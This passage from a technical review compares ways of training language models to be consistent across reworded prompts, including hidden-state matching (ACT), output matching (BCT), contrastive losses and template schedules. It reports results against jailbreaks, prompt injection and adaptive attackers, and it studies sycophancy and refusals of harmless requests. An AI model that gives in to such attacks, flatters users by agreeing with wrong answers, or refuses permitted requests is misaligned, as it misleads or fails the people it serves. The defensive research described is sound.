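Squared error with a frozen reference preserves the reference state itself, so the rest of the model receives roughly the input it received before training, whereas a contrastive loss preserves only how the states relate. Suppose training rotated all three states in the earlier example by 90 degrees, putting the variant at $(-3, 4)$, the reference at $(-4, 3)$ and the different request at $(3, 4)$. Every cosine would be the same, so the contrastive loss would still be 0.001, but the squared error between the variant and the reference's original, frozen state would be 36. The different request would now have that original state, and later layers might treat it as if it were the reference request.

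A contrastive method therefore needs a task loss, such as cross-entropy on correct answers, to keep the states usable, while ACT can do without one. A contrastive method also needs negatives that call for a different response, and it must process several prompts in each training step. Squared error needs only pairs, but the reference in each pair must be worth copying.

For true paraphrases, a contrastive loss has the advantage of letting two wordings keep different states, as long as each remains closer to the other than to different requests, whereas squared error penalises every remaining difference. This looser target also allows the shortcut that CoIN's loss permits, because anything that separates the examples in a batch will satisfy it. Squared error leaves less room for that shortcut, but it doesn't directly preserve the difference between two similar requests.

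*CDAE* (2026) combines the two for vectors that represent whole sentences. Its contrastive term matches each sentence with a perturbed version, using the rest of the batch as negatives. A squared-error term pulls the output for the perturbed version towards the clean sentence's original vector, and another keeps the output for the clean sentence close to that vector. This last term resembles the harmless-prompt term that Shah and colleagues added to ACT.

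None of these studies compares squared error with a contrastive loss on the same layers, tokens and prompt pairs. Gautam and colleagues tested four distances, all without negatives, and Sadrieh and Štefánik tested no squared-error loss on hidden states. Both Yan and colleagues and Aissi and colleagues compared their contrastive losses only with training that had no hidden-state loss. Their gains could therefore come from the negatives, from pulling equivalent prompts together, or from both.

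## Loss weight, trainable parameters and damage to other abilities

The loss weight, the learning rate, the number of updates and the choice of trainable parameters all affect how much training changes a model. The change must be large enough to correct the model's sensitivity to paraphrase but small enough to avoid damaging unrelated abilities.

### Why a small loss can have a large effect

Irpan and colleagues weighted the ACT loss by 0.0001 and the BCT loss by 1. They found that 0.0001 worked well for ACT across model sizes, and they note that "even small activation-based gradients can cause large changes to model behavior".

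One reason is the number of values the loss constrains. In Gemma 3 4B, a hidden state has 2,560 entries and ACT compares it after all 34 layers, so each matched token has 87,040 target values, and six closing template tokens have more than half a million. By comparison, BCT's cross-entropy has one target token at each answer position.

Another reason is that all prompts pass through the same weights, so a correction learned from jailbreaks also changes how the model processes harmless requests, such as one for a recipe. When the loss covers the closing template tokens, it also acts on tokens that every prompt contains.

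The weight of 0.0001 is also larger than it looks, because Irpan and colleagues sum the squared differences within each vector instead of averaging them. In Gemma 3 4B, this is equivalent to a weight of about 0.25 on the average squared difference per entry.

### When the weight matters

If ACT is the only loss, its weight may hardly matter. Irpan and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. Gradient clipping also removes the weight's effect when gradients are large enough to be clipped.

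Shah and colleagues clipped gradients at a length of 1. Their formula lacks the small multiplier that Irpan and colleagues use, and it sums over layers and tokens instead of averaging. For a 36-layer model such as Qwen3 8B, with six matched tokens, the loss from Shah and colleagues as written would be about two million times as large as the one from Irpan and colleagues for the same hidden states. Both groups still trained models that resisted attacks better. With a single loss, the learning rate affects the size of each step more than the loss weight does.

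The weight becomes important when the trainer adds a second loss. Suppose the alignment gradient has length 50 and the task gradient has length 1. Clipping their sum to length 1 divides both by about 50, which limits the harm from one unusual batch but leaves the alignment gradient 50 times as long as the task gradient. A weight of 0.02 on the alignment loss would make them equal in length. Trainers can measure both gradients on a few batches and use the task gradient's length divided by the alignment gradient's length as a starting weight.

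### Adding ACT to BCT

ACT compares states on the prompt and BCT trains on the response, so a trainer can use both at once. Irpan and colleagues tested the combination against jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the settings that had worked best for each method alone. The table shows averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Method | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
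|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Adding ACT to BCT made almost no difference, and the confidence intervals for BCT alone and the combination overlap on both measures. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT's gradient dominated because ACT's loss weight was very small.

AdamW makes this explanation more plausible. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 0.01 from ACT and 1 from BCT. When the model trains on ACT alone, AdamW scales the 0.01 up to a normal step. In the combined run, it scales the sum, 1.01, so ACT contributes only about 1% of the step. A loss weight that works well for ACT alone can therefore be far too small when the losses are combined. The experiment tried only one balance between the losses, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from combining them at a different balance.

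Gautam and colleagues combined pairs of hidden-layer losses on three models, alternating the losses between batches or training with one and then the other. On wrapped sycophancy prompts, the combinations rarely beat the better single method, and an improvement on one measure often came with a decline on another. In some cases there was little room to improve; on Gemma 3 4B, for example, ACT alone had already reduced BRR on MMLU to 0.001.

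### How many weights to train

LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and the constant $\alpha$ scales its size. Gautam and colleagues mostly used rank 8 with $\alpha = 16$.

In Gautam and colleagues' MLPCT experiments on Gemma 3 4B, adapting more of the attention matrices reduced BRR further. Adapting $W_Q$ and $W_V$ reduced it by 87%, adding $W_K$ brought the reduction to 89%, and adapting all four matrices brought it to 93%. They conclude that the model needs full control over how attention moves information, because the MLP weights cannot change.

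The gain could also come from having more trainable weights, since going from two matrices to four doubles their number, from about 2.2 million to 4.5 million.

For AttCT, raising the rank from 8 to 32 quadrupled the number of trainable weights without helping. BRR rose from 0.005 to 0.011 on MMLU and stayed at 0.023 on a separate held-out set. BRR was already near zero at rank 8, so a higher rank might still help on a harder problem.

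Shah and colleagues chose the LoRA rank, $\alpha$ and matrices separately for each model, looking for the largest change that did not destabilise the model's generated text. Against jailbreaks, they used rank 8 for Qwen3 1.7B and rank 64 for the other four models. Against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, they adapted only $W_O$ in Phi-4-reasoning, at rank 16 and half the usual learning rate.

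BCT needed less tuning than ACT. Shah and colleagues used nearly the same BCT recipe for every model because they found training on outputs "slightly more stable". They deliberately chose ACT settings close to the limit of what each model could tolerate, which makes side effects more likely.

ACT also ran for up to 70 epochs, while most BCT runs lasted four to six. Because ACT used only about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 harmless prompts, 70 epochs in batches of 32 is roughly 200 to 450 updates, depending on how the batches mix the two kinds of prompt. That is fewer than the 500 updates in Gautam and colleagues' single pass over 4,000 prompts.

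### The cost on MMLU

After jailbreak training, all five of Shah and colleagues' models scored lower on MMLU, and ACT cost more than BCT in each:

| Model | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

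Scores fell by an average of 5.0 points with ACT and 1.7 with BCT. With ACT, the confidence intervals before and after training overlap only for Gemma 4 E4B.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from unfinished reasoning rather than missing knowledge. These models reason before they answer, and Shah and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model hit the token limit before it finished reasoning. They don't report how often this happened.

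BCT sometimes damaged other abilities more than ACT did. In the prompt-injection experiments, it lowered Phi-4-reasoning's MMLU score to 58.1%, compared with 73.3% for ACT. The model's accuracy on simple classification tasks without any attack fell from 69.6% to 6.7% after BCT training. Shah and colleagues found BCT settings that avoided this collapse, but those settings gave a weaker defence against attackers that adapt to the model.

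Irpan and colleagues found much smaller changes after using ACT to train models against sycophancy. MMLU accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points on three Gemma models and fell by about 2.5 points on Gemma 2 2B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They find the gains interesting because ACT never trains the models on correct answers. They suggest that ignoring irrelevant text may help the model focus on relevant text, or that the training may prepare it for multiple-choice questions.

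The two sets of results differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy training used multiple-choice questions, the same format as MMLU. Their reference states led to many different answers, while Shah and colleagues' jailbreak references all led to refusals.
- The sycophancy loss covered the words of the question. The jailbreak loss covered only template tokens, which also end every MMLU prompt.
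- Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs by a score that included MMLU accuracy on validation data. Shah and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on ten harmful requests, so a loss of general knowledge did not count against it.
- Irpan and colleagues' models answered without the long reasoning that Shah and colleagues' models produce.

Irpan and colleagues report no MMLU scores for ACT after jailbreak training, which would have made a closer comparison.

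Gautam and colleagues' sycophancy results also suggest that ACT can do little damage to other abilities. Across five models, it changed MMLU accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.5 points. Their MLPCT and AttCT experiments on Gemma 3 4B used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about a thirtieth of the $10^{-4}$ that Shah and colleagues used for ACT against jailbreaks. If their ACT runs used a similarly low rate, either that or the different task could explain the smaller damage. Training with ACT on the same jailbreak pairs at several learning rates, and comparing MMLU accuracy at equal attack success, would help to separate the two explanations.

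Gautam and colleagues also tested general ability after jailbreak training, with 1,500 questions on arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. Scores stayed within about 1.3 points of the original models'. This is limited evidence that the training preserves other abilities, because BCT and MLPCT barely reduced jailbreaks in these experiments. For both Gemma 3 models, every trained version also has the same score as the untrained one to three decimal places. Training that changes a model's behaviour would normally change at least a few answers out of 1,500, so the evaluation may have run without the trained LoRA matrices.

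ACT can damage a model's other abilities with little gain in robustness. When Gautam and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B against prefill attacks, where the loss has almost nothing to correct, MMLU accuracy fell from 59.4% to 50.6% and the attacks remained nearly as effective as before.

Some damage comes from fine-tuning in general. In the experiments on distressed replies, ACT lowered Gemma 3 27B's MMLU accuracy from 78.6% to 74.9%, but the control, ordinary instruction training without a consistency loss, lowered it to 74.8%.

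### Holding ordinary prompts in place

Shah and colleagues' harmless-prompt term adds the same loss on unaltered prompts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda_{\text{benign}}\,L_{\text{benign}}$$

On ordinary prompts, $L_{\text{benign}}$ penalises drift in the model's states for ACT and trains the model to repeat its original answer for BCT. These prompts come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The weight $\lambda_{\text{benign}}$ was 1 in all ACT runs except prompt-injection training on GPT-OSS-20B, where it was 2.

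ACT's version corrects the model's drift after it happens rather than preventing it. It protects only the prompts it includes and others that the model processes similarly.

The earlier example with a single matrix of weights shows the limit. The variant has input $(1, 0)$, and its state has to move by $(-1, 1)$ to reach the target. Suppose a harmless prompt has input $(0.8, 0.6)$. Without the extra term, its state would move by $(-0.8, 0.8)$. The only matrix change that corrects the variant and leaves this prompt alone is

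$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4/3 \\ 1 & -4/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The state of a third prompt, with input $(0, 1)$, would not have moved under ACT alone. It now moves by $(4/3, -4/3)$, further than the variant's state. A real model has far more dimensions and may avoid such a severe trade-off. Still, holding Alpaca prompts in place doesn't guarantee that MMLU questions stay in place, and the jailbreak runs that lost five points on average all used this term.

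Gautam and colleagues tried a different safeguard with AttCT. They mixed in general instruction data with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original model's at every prompt token. They ran the test on Gemma 3 4B with wrapped sycophancy prompts:

| Mixing ratio | BRR on MMLU | Reduction | BRR on held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 99% | 0.023 |
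| 0.1 | 0.017 | 97% | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.229 | 56% | 0.279 |

At a ratio of 10, the general data may have left too few updates for AttCT. That can't explain the result at 0.1, where AttCT should have kept about nine tenths of its updates but BRR on the held-out set still more than quadrupled. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the general data interferes with the attention loss. They give no accuracy figures for the mixed runs, so the table shows how much adding general data raised BRR but not whether it protected the model's other abilities.

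They added the penalty because AttCT seemed to make the model incoherent, but later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug. Because such a safeguard weakens the training, it makes sense to rule out a bug before adding one.

### Signs of trouble during training

The alignment loss can fall smoothly while the model's behaviour gets worse, as happened in the experiments on distressed replies. Trainers therefore need to test the model's answers on held-out prompts throughout training, along with its accuracy on ordinary questions.

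The length of the gradient before clipping is another useful measure, because a sudden jump points to an unusual batch or an unstable update. If clipping shortens every gradient, changing the loss weight may have little effect, and lowering the learning rate is the more direct remedy. Trainers can also track how far the hidden states on harmless prompts drift, even if the loss doesn't include that distance.

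Generated text can show signs of damage that don't appear in a loss curve, such as empty replies, repeated phrases, reasoning that never ends and refusals of harmless requests. The original model should be tested in the same way, with the same generation settings. Shah and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning often fell into endless loops when it always chose the most probable next token, so they used random sampling for that model.

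Training against one fault can also worsen another. After MLPCT on sycophancy, Gemma 3 27B's average frustration score under repeated rejection rose from 4.5 to 5.9 out of 10. Africa and Mani tested their deliberately faulty models on StrongREJECT, which scores compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. They recommend testing models for harmful behaviour both before and after consistency training.

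## Whether alignment beats output matching and varied training prompts

Two ways of making a model robust to paraphrase are simpler than a hidden-layer loss. One is ordinary fine-tuning on several phrasings of each task, with the correct answer as the target for every phrasing. The other is output-level consistency training. Neither requires matching tokens, choosing layers or picking a distance measure, so a hidden-layer loss is worth using only if it does better than both.

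### A controlled comparison on task templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik ran the most careful comparison on reworded prompts. Their prompt pairs are alternative task templates. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. The test tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or working out what a pronoun refers to, did not appear in training. They trained all the weights of the two smaller models and used LoRA for the two larger ones.

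Four of the methods use only cross-entropy on the correct answers and differ in how they arrange the templates:

- "single" uses one template per dataset;
- "shuffled" mixes all templates and examples at random;
- "all in one batch" puts every template of an example into the same batch;
- "one at a time" uses a single template in each batch and changes it between batches.

The other two methods add a loss, either PPCL's output-matching penalty or CoIN's contrastive loss on hidden states. Both need templates that share the same expected answer, so they train on a slightly smaller set. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore also ran the shuffled schedule on that smaller set as a control. Each cell gives the Rouge-L score averaged over templates, then the score with the worst template:

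| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| Shuffled, smaller set | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
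| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

On the two small models, training on one template at a time gave the best average and beat both added losses on the worst template. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because five passes over the single-template data raised the averages only to 0.519 and 0.494.

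Results are less consistent for the 8-billion-parameter models. CoIN has the highest average on Qwen3 8B and the highest worst-template score on Llama 3.1 8B. PPCL has a higher average than training on one template at a time on both models. Most of these differences are small, and in Sadrieh and Štefánik's significance tests, an added loss beat the best schedule only on Qwen3 8B's average, with CoIN. Several methods that use many templates also had lower worst-template scores on Llama 3.1 8B than single-template training.

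The control on the smaller set is the fairest comparison for the added losses. CoIN's average was 0.020 lower than this control on both small models and about 0.010 higher on both large ones. PPCL ranged from 0.028 lower to 0.015 higher. The effect of the contrastive loss may therefore depend on model size or on the use of LoRA, since the two changed together in this experiment.

All the methods left a large gap between the best and worst template. With scores averaged over the four models, the gap was about 57% for single-template training, 47% for PPCL, 43% for CoIN, 42% for training on one template at a time, and 40% for training on all templates in one batch.

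The scoring method also affects the ranking. When Sadrieh and Štefánik scored each model by which of the listed answers it assigned the highest probability, PPCL had the best average on Llama 3.1 8B, at 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for shuffling. On Qwen3 8B, all the methods scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Choosing from a list is easier than writing the answer, so it hides some of the sensitivity to wording.

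### What the comparison leaves open

Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every combination of model and loss, but took CoIN's temperature of 0.05 and weight of 1,000 from the original work without tuning them. They did tune PPCL's weight on the two small models. On Qwen3 0.6B, weights from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results, while a weight of 100 cut the average score to 0.353. CoIN could also have a range of good settings that doesn't include the values they used.

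They argue that poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because CoIN did change the hidden states it targets. But those states come at the end of the answer rather than the end of the prompt. The comparison is strong evidence against CoIN as published, but weaker evidence against hidden-layer losses in general, because it includes no method like ACT, which matches states before the answer by squared error.

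PPCL's failure is easier to understand. Cross-entropy had already trained every template towards the same answer, so there was little divergence left for the explicit penalty to remove. On Llama 3.2 1B, with new examples of the training tasks, the divergence between templates at the first answer token was 0.109 after single-template training. Putting all templates in one batch, with no consistency loss, reduced it to 0.026, and PPCL reduced it to 0.024. On unseen tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, the highest of any method on that model.

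Single-template training had the lowest divergence on those unseen tasks, 0.070, although it also had the lowest scores.

### Conflicting gradients

To find out why the arrangement of templates matters, Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template. Suppose a model has two weights, and two templates of the same example give the gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. Both gradients would decrease the first weight, but they would move the second in opposite directions. The opposing parts cancel in the average, $(2, 0)$, so the second weight doesn't move and the average is about 11% shorter than either gradient.

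In the two Llama models, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% (1B) and 64% (8B) of the trainable weights. Averaging the gradients across templates removed roughly a fifth of their length. Their mean cosine similarity was still about 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. Conflict was most common in the early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it affected 81% of attention weights in the first layer and 57% in the last, which fits the idea that early layers handle the particular words of a prompt.

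The percentages make the disagreement between templates look larger than it is. A weight counts as contested if any two templates disagree, however slightly, and the chance of that rises with the number of templates. With five templates and random signs, $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 94%, of the weights would be contested. The templates therefore agree far more often than chance would predict.

Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that mixing templates in a batch forces the optimiser to reconcile competing updates, and that training on one template at a time avoids this. This is plausible, but the competing updates still arrive in successive batches, and with a small learning rate several successive steps add up to nearly the same change as one averaged step. If each example has eight templates and all of them go into one batch, the batch also has room for only an eighth as many different examples.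 That loss of variety could hurt training even if the gradients never conflicted.

The scores are ambiguous too. Putting all templates in one batch gave the highest worst-template score on both small models (0.452 and 0.379), but it scored lower with the best template.

### When a wording helps one question and hurts another

Average accuracy over a dataset can hide much of a model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with template A and only the second with template B. Its accuracy is 50% with both templates, so the gap is zero, even though switching templates changes whether it gets each question right.

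Sadrieh measures how much a comparison of template averages misses:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template's average}}{\text{average gap between best and worst template on a single example}}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 1. It would be 0 if one template were always best and another always worst. Across the test datasets and models, $\rho$ averaged 0.54. It exceeded 0.70 on a word-meaning task and some of the inference tasks, but was only 0.15 on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything.

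A high value can also come from guessing, so it doesn't necessarily mean that particular wordings suit particular questions. A model that effectively guesses on a hard task would scatter right and wrong answers across the 15 templates, and most questions would get at least one of each. Qwen3 8B averages 41%, well below the 66% for Qwen3 0.6B, and part of that gap could be because the stronger model guesses less.

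Sadrieh also reports the variance of each example's score across templates:

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_l - \bar s)^2$$

Here $s_l$ is the score with template $l$, $\bar s$ is the average score and $k$ is the number of templates. An example that the model gets right with five of ten templates has a variance of 0.25, and one it gets right with nine has a variance of 0.09. The reported average covers only examples that the model gets right with at least one template, so examples it always gets wrong, which have zero variance, don't lower the average.

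This measure allowed a more direct test of the gradient conflict. Sadrieh calculated the gradient for each template, discarded a fifth of its entries, and chose for each weight the sign with the greater total magnitude. The update then averaged only the entries with that sign. For gradients of $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, ordinary averaging gives $(2, -1)$, while this method gives $(2, -3)$ if no entries are discarded.

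On the two small models, the method roughly halved the variance compared with the other methods. It reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B. This is better evidence that conflict matters than the comparison of schedules, because the batches stay the same and only the way of combining gradients changes. The worst template's average score improved much less, so the method mainly helped individual examples.

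The advantage disappeared on the larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. On these models, some methods with an added loss had lower variance. PPCL led on every measure on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. CoIN had one of the best combinations of accuracy and variance on Qwen3 8B. Even so, Sadrieh found that at least one simple schedule always matched or beat CoIN on each measure taken separately.

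The thesis and the paper come from the same project, but their results favour different schedules. In the thesis, nearly all the methods were trained on the same smaller set of templates. Shuffling had the highest accuracy on three of the four models, and one template at a time led only on Llama 3.2 1B. The ranking of schedules is therefore less certain than the finding that several templates beat one. On Qwen3 8B, training on one single template rather than another changed the score by 8.4 Rouge-L points, while no method in the paper's comparison gained more than 3.9 points over single-template training. Adding templates generally raised accuracy and reduced variance, though each further template helped less.

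### Misspelled, altered and paraphrased instructions

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared a hidden-layer loss with simpler remedies on a different kind of prompt pair. Each pair consisted of an instruction and a variant with either misspellings or replaced words, chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks.

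Agrawal and colleagues average the hidden states of the original instruction and of its variant at one layer, the middle one in Llama, and minimise the cosine distance between the two averages. They turn the LoRA matrices off for the original instruction, so its average is a fixed target. They describe the method as similar to the one in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023), but that paper uses output-level consistency training. It matches output probabilities and trains only a soft prompt, a set of trainable vectors placed before the instruction. The result from Agrawal and colleagues is therefore a test of a hidden-layer loss, unlike the earlier work.

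The main alternative was self-denoising, in which the model first rewrites the damaged instruction and then follows the corrected version. The table shows the share of accuracy lost because of the damage:

| Method | Replaced words | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Hidden-state alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Self-denoising, no training | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Self-denoising, trained and repeated | 7.2% | 3.0% |

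Alignment reduced the overall loss by 33.8%, while self-denoising reduced it by 41.7% in its simplest form and 59.2% in its trained form. A majority vote over five rewritten instructions reduced it by 33.3%, about the same as alignment.

The trained version is the fairest comparison with alignment because it used the same 2,900 instruction pairs and LoRA settings. It did better than alignment on both kinds of damage, but needs up to five extra model calls per instruction. Agrawal and colleagues took the shared settings from earlier work rather than tuning them for alignment, and they tried only one layer per model and one kind of pooling.

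Alignment did beat untrained self-denoising on replaced words, which are closer to paraphrases than misspellings are. Unlike a misspelled word, which has an obvious correction, a good paraphrase contains nothing to correct. Self-denoising could still rewrite a paraphrase into a more familiar form, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test this and left paraphrases to future work.

Sun and colleagues did use true paraphrases. GPT-4 rephrased about 1,000 training instructions, and the test instructions came from graduate students who wrote their own wording for each task. The training loss combined cross-entropy with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on differences between the output probabilities for a paraphrase and for the reference instruction. The table shows accuracy with the students' instructions on MMLU and on BBL, a collection of varied reasoning tasks:

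| Model and benchmark | Before training | Soft prompt, paraphrases only | Soft prompt, output matching added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | 47.5% | 47.6% | 47.9% |
| Flan-T5 3B, BBL | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| Alpaca 7B, MMLU | 39.7% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Alpaca 7B, BBL | 42.9% | 43.0% | 46.6% |

Nearly all the gain came from the output-matching penalty, which seems to contradict the results for PPCL, but the two experiments used different kinds of starting model. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained base models, which had a lot to learn from the correct answers. Sun and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and changed only the soft prompt, so cross-entropy on paraphrases may have added little. When they trained all the weights instead, accuracy fell in every case without the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the drop or produced a slight gain.

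There is some evidence that output matching adds a benefit beyond varied training prompts on true paraphrases, but Sun and colleagues did not include a hidden-layer loss in their comparison.

### ACT against BCT on wrapped prompts

Direct comparisons between hidden-state and output matching use wrapped prompts. BCT is close to ordinary training on varied prompts, except that its target answers come from the model itself rather than a dataset.

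Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well in five models, though ACT tended to reduce it more and BCT tended to help accuracy more on unaltered MMLU questions. Both were simpler to keep up to date than fine-tuning on answers from older models, which did worse than BCT in almost every sycophancy test.

In the experiment on combining the two losses, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash an average of 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, but the BCT model answered fewer harmless requests. On one of the two jailbreak test sets, BCT reduced attack success from 67.8% to 2.9%.

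That difference in helpfulness is less certain than the difference in safety, because the tests had only 191 harmless requests and the confidence intervals overlap. Irpan and colleagues chose their models by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, which is about 0.84 for BCT and 0.73 for ACT when calculated from the test averages. They also found BCT settings with milder effects on both measures, and expect adding harmless examples to the training data to reduce unnecessary refusals.

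Shah and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with five models that reason before answering. Against fixed jailbreaks, ACT left attack success at 4% or less in four of the five, and BCT did slightly worse on the three models that had been easiest to attack. The difference was larger against adaptive attackers, which learn from the target model's responses and succeeded almost every time against models trained with neither method. ACT reduced their success to near zero in three models and BCT was much less reliable, but the two were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B.

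Results on prompt injection were more mixed. One set of fixed attacks against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 29.6% of the time after ACT and 4.4% after BCT, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 37.0% of the time after ACT and 57.4% after BCT. ACT also did better against adaptive attacks on three other models, though neither method protected Gemma 4 E4B. BCT did better on Phi-4-reasoning but made the model much worse at its ordinary work. A ranking based on fixed attacks may therefore not hold against attackers who can adapt.

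### Results by type of threat

Gautam and colleagues applied the two approaches to six kinds of failure. They tested five models on sycophancy and jailbreaks but only Gemma 3 27B on personas and repeated rejection.

| Failure | BCT | Hidden-state losses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong suggestion | weaker than the hidden-state losses | AttCT and ACT strongest |
| Jailbreaks | little effect | AttCT strongest, ACT within the margin of error |
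| Adopting a persona from facts in the prompt | eliminated | MLPCT eliminated it, AttCT helped partly, ACT was inconsistent |
| Continuing a harmful reply already begun | eliminated | almost no effect |
| Distress after repeated rejection | almost eliminated | worse than before training |
| Misbehaving under a particular system prompt | almost eliminated | not tested |

The hidden-state losses failed on replies already begun and on repeated rejection because of the limits on matching tokens described earlier. BCT needs only a good answer to copy, and it worked in both cases.

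Having a matching reference prompt doesn't always make a hidden-state loss work well. In the persona tests, the same question appeared with and without the added facts, yet the three hidden-state losses gave three different results. MLPCT stopped the model from taking on harmful personas but also made its answers worse when the persona was harmless, a side effect that BCT avoided.

The hidden-state losses may have looked better on sycophancy partly because the BCT run on Gemma 3 4B failed, although Irpan and colleagues had used BCT successfully on that model.

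Training against one failure sometimes affected another. BCT on jailbreaks alone also reduced sycophancy, and MLPCT on sycophancy made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. But training against distress with the hidden-state losses made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Why the jailbreak results disagree

Shah and colleagues found that ACT was about as good as BCT even against fixed jailbreaks, whereas Irpan and colleagues found it much worse in that type of test. Adaptive attacks therefore can't fully explain why their results differ.

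A short shared suffix is not a sufficient explanation either, since Shah and colleagues got strong results by matching only about six template tokens.

The type of model is a more likely explanation for the different results. Irpan and colleagues turned off Gemini's reasoning, so BCT trained it on the answer alone. With a reasoning model, BCT also trains on the reasoning, though only some of it affects whether the model refuses. ACT's target stays the same. Shah and colleagues suggest that BCT teaches a model to refuse when its reasoning leads to a refusal. When they inserted reasoning in favor of complying, BCT models often complied, while ACT models mostly still refused.

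Training strength also differed. Irpan and colleagues chose settings that balanced safety against helpfulness, which would tend to rule out training as aggressive as Shah and colleagues' ACT runs. Some of ACT's apparent advantage on reasoning models could therefore come from more aggressive training.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off, using the same pairs for ACT and BCT. Comparing the two methods at equal MMLU accuracy and an equal rate of refusing harmless requests would account for how strongly each was trained.

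### Whether output matching also aligns hidden states

In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, activation distance rose during BCT, so hidden states seemed to move apart as the model was trained to match outputs. If output matching had brought them together, a separate hidden-layer loss might be redundant.

Irpan and colleagues describe the plot as showing how BCT affects the ACT loss, which compares the trained model's state on the variant with the original model's state on the reference. Suppose the reference starts at $(3, 4)$ and the variant at $(4, 3)$, a squared distance of 2. If BCT moved both to $(6, 6)$, the trained model would process the two prompts identically, but the ACT loss would rise to $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$ because its target stays at $(3, 4)$. The measured rise therefore shows that BCT moves the states away from ACT's target, but not that the trained model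 treats the two prompts less alike.

Sun and colleagues' output matching brought hidden states closer on paraphrased instructions in three of four groups of tasks. They measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one, using the next-to-last layer at the first answer token. The largest fall, from 30.1 to 27.9, came with the largest gain in accuracy, but in one group accuracy improved even though the distance rose slightly. *Flip-Flop Consistency* also found greater similarity in the last layer just before the answer. A state at that point largely determines the next token, so matching outputs constrains it directly. The ACT loss averages over every layer and every shared token, and output matching constrains most of those states much less.

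Training on varied templates can align hidden states without a consistency loss. On Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity gap that Sadrieh and Štefánik introduced with CoIN, measured at the last prompt token, rose from 0.086 after training on a single template to 0.260 after training on varied templates one at a time. With PPCL, it was 0.117. On Qwen3 8B, the same change in templates raised the gap only from 0.021 to 0.022.
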